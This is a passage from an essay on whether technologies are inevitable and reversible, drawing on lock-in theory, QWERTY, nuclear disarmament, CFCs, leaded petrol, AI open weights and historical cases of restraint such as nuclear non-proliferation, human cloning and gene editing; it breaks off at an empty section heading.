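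This evidence concerns adoption rather than invention. Most countries import most of their technology, and for these twenty technologies Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention. They also expect the theory to fit cutting-edge technology less well, because a few powerful states can agree to keep it to themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Since there is only one world history, the data contain few independent shifts in power, even with many records of adoption. The statistical tests make it less likely that adoption drives the distribution of power in the short run, but they can't rule out that a third factor drives both.

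The results also pose a problem for a strong thesis of inevitability, because they show competitive pressure rising and falling. Sweden could do without railways for decades while its rulers felt safe. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related objection to the Mechanize essay. He thinks that humanity coordinates badly at present but is learning to act more deliberately, and that a civilisation able to do so could choose which technologies to develop. He may be too hopeful about the trend, but anyone who calls a technology inevitable because states compete is also predicting that they will go on competing in the same way.

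### A conjecture with no date

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", somebody will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. This claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, doesn't depend on any particular rivalry.

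Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, so war, collapse or a permanent halt to research could still prevent a technology. It concerns capabilities, which are broader than inventions. Crossing an ocean in a day is a capability, and the conjecture doesn't specify whether people do it by aeroplane or by something else. It also sets no date, so a world that obtained some capability a thousand years later than it could have would still fit. Of the four questions, the conjecture therefore covers only whether a capability will be obtained.

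Bostrom's conjecture could be false in at least two ways. Some possible technology may be so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it. Or research may continue in general while everyone permanently avoids one part of it. People who favour restraint hope for the second, which Bostrom in effect predicts won't happen. But since he sets no deadline, the absence of a capability today can't show that the conjecture is false.

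Drago similarly accuses the Mechanize founders of making their thesis unfalsifiable. They begin by saying that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions exist. When they discuss nuclear power and human cloning, they narrow the claim to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. Drago thinks they then judge a technology's advantage by whether it was developed, so any technology that was possible but never developed can't have been important.

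The charge is partly fair. For cloning, Barnett and colleagues do give a reason that doesn't depend on the outcome. They think cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. Even before any ban, somebody could have predicted from this that governments would find cloning easy to give up. But they don't say how long the world would have to go without clones, or without full automation, before they would admit a mistake. To make the claim testable, they would have to name a technology in advance, estimate its competitive advantage, and give a date by which its absence would count against the claim.

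Some of the other examples that Barnett and colleagues give are attempts to limit the spread of a technology that already existed, which is usually harder than not developing it. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep the designs of its industrial machines at home, and in the 1990s the United States gave up its restrictions on strong encryption within five years. Nuclear weapons are a more relevant example, and they call them the "true test" because nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. Yet only nine states have them, which is much better evidence that somebody will build such a weapon than that nobody can decline to. Technologies that governments held back despite expecting large gains would be a harder test of the thesis.

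### What can stay open

Even if a technology is bound to arrive, people may still decide what it is like. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known argument for this in 1984, in setting out an approach called the social construction of technology. In their example, the bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, young athletic men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders saw it as unsafe. For a time, makers offered many designs. Pinch and Bijker argued that a design does not win simply because it "works", since the groups first have to agree on what working means.

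Pinch and Bijker's clearest example is the air-filled tyre. Its supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which mattered little to racing cyclists, and many people found it ugly. Then riders with air tyres began winning races. Pinch and Bijker treat this as a change in what the tyre meant, from a cure for vibration to a way to go faster. A determinist could reply that competition favoured the faster tyre. Dafoe's point about scale is compatible with both views, because the form of the bicycle was open for years even if some kind of practical bicycle was nearly certain to appear.

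Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar position by asking what would happen if history ran again. He thinks early accidents matter a great deal, because people have explored only a small fraction of the enormous number of possible combinations of existing ideas, and a design that gets an early lead tends to keep it. But far fewer combinations may be useful, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He therefore expects the major kinds of technology to appear sooner or later, though policy can change their timing, order and details.

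People who want to use that freedom often speak of differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This is compatible with his completion conjecture because it concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the safeguard against it is twelve. If research funders can delay the technology by one year and bring the safeguard forward by two, the world will have the safeguard a year before it needs it, even though both still arrive.

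Drago sees no reason why tools for attacking computer systems must come before tools for defending them. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes. His main historical example is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors funded alternatives before they could compete, and costs fell as production grew. Solar power can now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues treat the absence of a substitute as a reason why a technology can't be refused, but if Drago is right, people can sometimes develop one.

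The renewable energy example has limits, which Drago partly admits. Developing renewables took decades, and the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change left time to do it. Renewables also didn't prevent the coal age. Differential development requires somebody to recognise the danger early, know what would protect against it, and find people to build the protection. Some safeguards are hard to test until the thing they guard against exists.

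Even so, the Mechanize founders' plans suggest that the order of development is not completely fixed. Drago points out that they are trying to bring full automation forward before anyone has built competitive tools that keep people in work. If they can do that without bringing everything else forward by the same amount, they are changing the order. Many people who don't want to stop AI care about the order. For example, Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, doesn't want to halt American AI progress unilaterally but thinks the path it takes matters.

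### When the case is strong

The evidence supports claims of inevitability much better for some technologies than for others. There is a strong case that somebody will develop a technology under five conditions.

- The builder gets a large advantage, and gets it soon. The advantage has to go to the builder in particular, because people may then build something even if everyone would be better off without it. A country that fears its neighbours, as Sweden did in 1853, will accept costs that it refused before.
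- There is no substitute. A government can give up one source of electricity if others are nearly as good. It will find it much harder to give up a weapon if its rivals have one and nothing else can deter them.
- Many actors are capable of building it. One departure then changes little, and an agreement to hold back has to bind more parties. This is also where simultaneous invention is most likely.
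- It is cheap. An expensive project needs a government or a large company behind it, which others can identify and put pressure on. A cheap one can survive with a handful of determined people.
- Rivals can't see what each other are doing. Even those who would gladly stop together may carry on because they can't tell whether the others have stopped. The United States raced against a German atomic bomb that Germany was not seriously building.

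The first two conditions give people a reason to build the technology, and the rest make it hard to stop them all. Strong encryption met nearly all of the conditions in the 1990s. It was valuable, ordinary locks could not replace it, many programmers could write it, copying it cost almost nothing, and governments could not watch every computer. Nuclear weapons also offer a huge advantage that nothing else does, but they need scarce material and large plants that inspectors have some chance of finding. So we can be fairly confident that some state would eventually have built the weapons, but much less confident about how many states would have, or when.

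People can also change these conditions. Subsidies can produce a substitute, and inspections can show each rival that the others have stopped. But a laboratory that publishes its methods because it thinks the technology is coming anyway makes development more likely, since the technology becomes cheaper to build and more people can build it.

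## When is it too late to reverse a technology that already exists?

By the time people want to reverse a technology, it is often already in wide use. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He argued that by the time the harm is visible, much of the economy depends on the technology, and changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow.

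The Collingridge dilemma is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that by the time a technology is established, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed around it, and they obstruct control.

Collingridge said that late change is expensive, not impossible. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply. So the useful question about an existing technology is what reversing it would cost and who would pay.

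### Why an early lead is hard to reverse

A technology becomes harder to reverse partly because many technologies improve as more people adopt them. Users find the faults, makers fix them, and suppliers appear. Economists call this increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) showed that under increasing returns, the order in which people happen to choose can decide which of two technologies wins.

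An example with invented numbers illustrates his model. Half of buyers prefer technology A, which is worth 10 points to them when new, compared with 7 for B. The other half prefer B by the same margin. Buyers arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology that is worth more to them at that moment. Each purchase of a technology adds one point to its value for later buyers.

| Buyer | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | Total so far (A–B) |
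|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | B | 10 | 11 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4–2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 | A | 15 | 9 | A | 6–2 |
| 9 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 7–2 |

The ninth buyer prefers B but buys A because A is now too far ahead, and everyone after that does the same. If a few more people who liked B had come early, B would have taken the whole market. A can win this way even if B would have become better with the same number of users, because nobody gains by being one of B's first few users.

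The market is now locked in, meaning that past investment, widespread use or habit makes changing course very costly. A subsidy of two points would have persuaded the ninth buyer to choose B. After another hundred sales of A, the next buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 102 points. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily shift such a market.

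His basic model makes lock-in look more automatic than it is, because it assumes that buyers can't wait or plan ahead and that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned B could have built a lead by selling it below cost to the first few customers.

Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Once most drivers keep to one side, a modest reward won't persuade any one of them to switch alone. But Sweden did switch from left to right, early on 3 September 1967, twelve years after about 83% of voters had rejected the idea in a referendum. The government could do what no single driver could because it moved everyone at once.

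As a large system grows, it also gathers costly equipment, along with trained engineers, companies and regulators, most of whom want it to keep growing. The American historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks, called this technological momentum. It gives society less influence over a mature system than over a young one. One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to power the manufacture of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, but people did not want to waste it, and in 1933 it became part of a new public power system, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Hughes thought even a mature system could change direction if enough of its parts came under pressure together.

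### The keyboard dispute

Economists have tested the idea of lock-in mostly on typewriters. In the years after 1867, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine so that the metal bars carrying the letters would jam less often, and ended up with a layout close to today's QWERTY. David (1985) pointed out in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that QWERTY's position was weak at first. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors soon had designs without the bars that jammed. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

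Then touch typing arrived, and teachers taught it on QWERTY from the start. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so by 1905 the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early and "on the wrong system".

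His main evidence that it was wrong was a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, later investigation showed that the Navy experiments were biased at best and fabricated at worst. A better-controlled government study in the mid-1950s did not confirm Dvorak's claims.

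Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their case, accepts that the past influences the present and denies only that it traps people in choices that no longer suit them. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for this in laboratory markets and found no case of people sticking with an inferior product. But laboratory subjects don't have years of habit to unlearn, and in David's account habit was the main obstacle to switching.

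Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. This is compatible with lock-in, since a layout that worked well to prevent typebars from jamming can stay in use after keyboards no longer have typebars.

David's critics make the stronger case that QWERTY was not a serious mistake, but they have not shown that people would choose it again if nobody had learned to type. In the theory set out in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users can remain stuck with an old technology as long as switching is more trouble than the new one is worth. Anyone can switch layouts for free in a computer's settings, but hardly anybody does, presumably because the gain isn't worth weeks of slow typing. The keyboard is therefore good evidence that people will leave a small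 improvement unused for a century, but poor evidence that they would put up with a large harm.

### What lasts and what needs renewing

Some parts of a technology can't be taken back, such as information that has already spread widely. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* wanted to print an article with guesses about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government went to court to stop it, failed, and confirmed some of the guesses by trying. A student then found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

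But a country needs more than information to build a bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several fields, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Plants wear out, specialists retire, and governments have to keep approving the money, so a country could keep every drawing and still lose the ability to build the weapon.

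MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that every country could lose much of the skill needed to design nuclear weapons, so that the weapons would in part be "uninvented". Their argument rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass it on by working together, and it can die out if nobody practises it. If all design work stopped for perhaps two generations, a government that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

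The history of the first bomb supports them. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague not to bother joining Los Alamos, because putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that an early plan for the laboratory made room for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because practical problems, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, had proved so hard.

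Copying the bomb was also hard. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain took five years, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Its team filled gaps between the explosive blocks with PVC tape. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design but spent several years learning to make it work.

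These durations can't show how much of the delay was due to missing skill. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and some programmes had more money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but they had better evidence from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers there told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of a bomb's actual power counted as pretty good. The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, but colleagues who favoured a ban didn't dispute the point.

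The main objection, made by Ford (2024) in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, is that a second attempt would be "vastly easier" than the first, because everyone now knows that the bomb works and many people understand the basics. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already conceded part of this. They also admitted that engineers can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and the explosives industry, and that a crude bomb might need much less skill than the ones governments have built.

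In the Nth Country Experiment, an American test in the 1960s, physicists without weapons experience tried to design a nuclear bomb from open sources. They believed they had succeeded, though the Nuclear Museum records that some experts doubted it. Either way, they had produced only a design on paper, and most of the trouble at Los Alamos came in turning designs into working parts.

Ford is right that no disarmament can be strictly irreversible. Yet he also complains that the United States ran down its weapons plants so far after the Cold War that it can't now make new warheads in significant numbers, and that rebuilding is "difficult, slow, and expensive". MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect this, and it happened in a country that never disarmed. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats irreversibility as something governments can increase by dismantling materials,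 skills and institutions together. The practical issue is how long rearmament would take. If it took years, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing and other countries would have time to respond, especially if the country still had to produce uranium or plutonium.

### Two technologies that governments reversed

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped introduce two chemicals that spread around the world and were later phased out by governments. One was tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops fuel from burning unevenly in an engine. The other was the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

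CFCs fit Collingridge's dilemma closely. They had been on sale for over forty years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the compounds could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in the rest. World production fell from around a million tonnes a year to almost nothing.

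Companies could replace CFCs without people having to give up refrigerators. Spray cans could use other gases, and electronics factories could clean circuit boards with water-based products, but chemical firms had to develop new refrigerants. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had wound down its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. The prospect of regulation helped create the substitutes that made stricter regulation possible. It also helped that a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and that its richer members paid poorer ones to convert.

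People still know how to make CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol banned. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one type had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell again. The ozone layer is taking longer to recover than the industry took to shut down. Scientists advising the treaty's members estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

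Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well, because people knew lead was poisonous long before the fuel went on sale in 1923. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 after handling the additive. Sales stopped for a time and resumed in 1926. The authorities lacked the will to act on the danger, and perhaps proof that exhaust fumes harmed the public.

The United States began to move away from leaded petrol in the 1970s. New cars were getting catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and they needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the converters. Refineries could replace lead by changing how they processed the oil or by adding other chemicals. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, and a full ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021,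 98 years after the first sale. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

A defender of inevitability can fairly call these easy cases. People wanted to drive and to keep food cold, and didn't care which chemicals made that possible. A country that gave the chemicals up also had no reason to fear that a rival would gain a military advantage by keeping them. But the cases still refute the general claim that a technology used everywhere will stay in use.

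### Published weights and the next model

Published AI weights are as hard to recall as the weapons report in the library. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to copy.

Sam Altman postponed an open-weight release in July 2025 so that OpenAI could run more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Before publishing the two gpt-oss models that August, OpenAI's staff trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The test was a sensible precaution, but it could only cover methods of misuse that the testers knew. If someone finds a better method a year later, OpenAI can't add a safeguard to the copies people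 have already downloaded.

Regulators have trouble withdrawing a model once its weights are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and ten days later Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order applied to DeepSeek's own chatbot, but by then Microsoft was already offering R1 from its own data centres.

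Open weights are in one respect harder to contain than the design of the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the bomb, but they still had to produce plutonium and learn to make the parts. Someone who downloads a model gets the finished product and needs none of the skill that went into training it. Large-scale use still takes chips and electricity, so governments keep some influence over who can run thousands of copies at once.

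Each time a frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time) trains a new model, it needs chips, power and people who know how to run very large training jobs. Some of that knowledge is tacit and stays in use only while someone funds the work. To stop the next model, a government would have to interrupt the supply of something the developer needs, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, but it wouldn't have to make anyone forget how to build one. The effect would depend partly on how closely open models follow the best closed ones and on who controls the supply of chips.

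Momentum makes reversal harder every year. Once a data centre is built, people will find uses for it, as they did for the dam at Muscle Shoals, and its owners will lobby for those uses. Ford's point about the bomb also applies to AI, because a developer that resumed work after a halt would start from everything already published and would know that the methods work.

The larger difference from CFCs and lead is that general AI may be harder to replace. Drivers didn't care what stopped their engines from knocking. Specialised systems might likewise satisfy many AI buyers who want particular results, such as better drug research or faster programming. But if buyers want a machine that can do any job, as the Mechanize founders expect, there may be no substitute to offer them.

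## How often have technologies called inevitable been held back?

CFCs and leaded petrol were fairly easy to give up. Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that somebody could have pursued. It is a harder test of inevitability claims when the gains look large and a rival might take them. There are more such cases than most people would guess, but many are weaker evidence than they first look, and nobody can use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

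### A list of 160 candidates

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has for several years collected cases in which somebody held back from a technology by choice, by agreement or because others forced them to. In online comments he made while working on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he described a preliminary list of about 160 candidates. He rated each one for how strong the restraint was and how well it would carry over to general AI, but he called the ratings subjective and said that many cases needed much more work.

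*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay for a debate among lawyers, presents about twenty technologies that were held back and argues that many people at the time had thought them inevitable. The reasons they were held back vary considerably.

| Cause | Example | Maas's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Mechanised sawmills in England | For centuries investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them |
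| Treaties | Weather control, which the United States tried in the Vietnam War | Treaties ended the programmes |
| Cost and risk | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Governments worried about both |
| Politics | OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | A committee stopped it |
| Norms and taste | Electric cars in the early 1900s | American buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine |
| Accident | Neural networks, the basis of today's AI | Early money and hardware went to a different approach |
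| Nobody saw it | The flying shuttle, a weaving device of 1733 | Weavers had worked for five thousand years without one |

Some of these cases don't involve restraint. Nobody had thought of the flying shuttle, so nobody could have decided against it. The sawmill investors were mistaken about the law and weren't trying to avoid any harm, though their case does show that a false belief can delay a technology for a very long time.

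Other entries on Maas's list are weaker examples of restraint. He includes a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, but the shoguns controlled gunmaking more than they abolished guns, and villagers kept large numbers of them to scare animals off their crops. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States put the needles into orbit in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites did the job better. Maas correctly says that the United States refrained from building a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, but Russia announced in 2018 that it was developing one.

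Radiological weapons are a better case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into spreading radioactive "death dust" over an enemy, then dropped the idea even though an attempt to ban it by treaty failed. But their armed forces don't seem to have found much use for it when they already had nuclear bombs.

### Resisting a temptation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has a narrower focus in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on that actor. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and work through a fixed set of questions, including how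 much value the actor gave up.

They have studied three cases in detail, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets out with rough estimates of the value at stake.

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) puts the cost at a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, and for decades most scientists also avoided the subject in print. One respected person can do a lot to end such a taboo. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the yearly number of papers rose more than twentyfold within about two years.

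In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow them. A board gets blamed if it approves a trial that goes wrong, but nobody holds it responsible for the lives a faster vaccine would have saved.

The third case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and by Korzekwa's account American safety rules made plants ten times as expensive to build. Plants got cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, then got more expensive, much faster in the United States than in France. Limits on use also slowed the technology's development, because building fewer plants gave companies fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Estimates of what these limits cost are rough. AI Impacts' list gives $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the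 countries that held back, while Korzekwa writes of tens of billions.

The sums are enormous, but it isn't clear that any particular person or organization had a strong incentive to pursue them, and Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason for doubt. Having the vaccines two months earlier would have benefited the public, but it would not obviously have earned Pfizer and Moderna more. Cleaner air from nuclear power also benefits everyone a little. Geoengineering may only be delayed, since warming isn't yet costly enough to make any government desperate.

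The Mechanize founders could therefore accept all three cases, since none of these technologies gave its builder the quick, overwhelming advantage that their argument requires. But the cases do show that regulators and scientific communities can keep a technology out of use even when society as a whole loses a great deal as a result, which a cruder theory of inevitability would not predict.

### Kennedy's nuclear powers

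Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, and for years experts expected them to spread widely. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, which found that the overwhelming majority of studies described the spread as inevitable. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make the bomb had so far given in to the temptation. Three countries had done so by then, and Canada was arguably already a counterexample.

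During his 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy made the first of two well-known forecasts, saying there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Five had tested a nuclear weapon by then. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints the forecast.

Kennedy made the second forecast as president, on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. But he added "unless we are successful", meaning in the talks. He was using the forecast to argue for an agreement by warning what would happen without one. If the forecast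 helped bring about the later treaties, it was partly a self-defeating prophecy, one that fails because people believe it and act to prevent it.

The actual number of nuclear-armed states was about six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, and India, which called its 1974 test peaceful. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

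Kennedy had seen a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa did get it, though often later than predicted, and South Africa has since dismantled its six warheads. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. The study's main error was the prediction that many more countries would follow as the bomb got cheaper.

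Carl Robichaud, who wrote the Asterisk article and runs grant-making on nuclear risk, thinks most countries considered building the bomb and decided against it. The United States promised to defend allies that didn't build one, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. After India's test, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on controls, and inspectors gradually got more powers. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud suspects the norm against having the bomb mattered even more than these measures.

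The effect of the norm against nuclear weapons is difficult to test, because the countries that observed it most faithfully often had a nuclear-armed ally and so needed the bomb least. For West Germany and Japan, American protection was in effect a substitute. Sweden is harder to explain this way because it was officially neutral and still gave up a serious weapons programme, though its military planners quietly counted on American help in a war.

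Maas writes that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. That total includes programmes that were only considered. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea. Seventeen of them started a weapons programme (sixteen in another version of Bleek's summary), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that explored nuclear weapons never got them, but about 60% of those that started a programme did. Most countries that held back did so early, before their governments had committed much money or prestige.

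Non-proliferation limited which countries have the bomb, but it didn't stop those that already had it from building more. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

### A reactor in an aeroplane

In 1946 the American air force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Its jet engines would heat air with a reactor instead of by burning fuel. But a shield thick enough to protect the crew made the aircraft too heavy, and a lighter one let too much radiation through.

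The engineers made real progress, and in 1956 they ran a jet engine on reactor heat in a ground test in Idaho. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber carried a small working reactor on 47 flights, but only to test the shielding, and ordinary engines drove the aircraft. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but supporters of the American project used it to demand more money.

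Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft project in March 1961. He told Congress that it had taken nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then long-range missiles could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, and ordinary bombers could refuel in the air. The Soviet Union flew a reactor in a converted bomber in the 1960s, but it gave up as well.

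Maas attributes this to "risk concerns and costs". Both played a part. A crash, for example, would have scattered radioactive material over the countryside. But Kennedy's main complaint was that the aircraft didn't work well enough to be worth having. If it had seemed likely to win a war, he would probably have funded it and accepted the risk.

So the case is weak evidence that governments can refuse a valuable weapon, but better evidence about which projects are easy to stop. The government paid for nearly all of the work, the project produced nothing to sell or use along the way, and one person could decide to end it.

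### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Many people concluded that a human clone would follow within a few years. That year Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, argued in a book that new reproductive technologies would inevitably spread and that the global market would defeat governments' attempts to control them. In January 1998 a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, said he would clone a person. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence.

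Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, no one has publicly shown that a human child has been. Yet companies clone dogs and horses for customers, and in 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly. Thousands of fertility clinics handle human eggs every day. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law that specifically bans it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding.

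Human cloning has most likely been held back by danger and lack of demand. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team got two healthy monkeys from 79 embryos. A doctor who tried to clone a person would expect miscarriages and sick babies, and would probably face legal action. Few people want a clone enough to accept those risks, because infertile couples have other ways to have children. The Mechanize founders' explanation, that cloning gives nobody a competitive edge, also fits. But Silver claimed that the market would supply something if even a few rich customers wanted it, and on human cloning he has so far been wrong.

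Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the person can pass on to their children. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it.

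Less than three years later, in November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born the next year. The fathers had HIV, but clinics already used sperm washing as a standard way to avoid passing the virus to a child, so the editing met no urgent medical need. The edits also didn't reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and some cells may not have been edited. His team had forged ethics papers. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

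People who had said "somebody will do it anyway" were soon proved right by one determined scientist with a few colleagues and some money. But other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and for at least five years after his conviction nobody else announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but he didn't go ahead after his health ministry called it premature. The norm against the practice didn't prevent the first case, but it seems to have kept the practice from spreading.

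That could change. In 2025 American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing. If editing becomes safe and can prevent serious diseases or improve a child's prospects, parents will have much more reason to want it than they had to want a clone.

### When restraint failed

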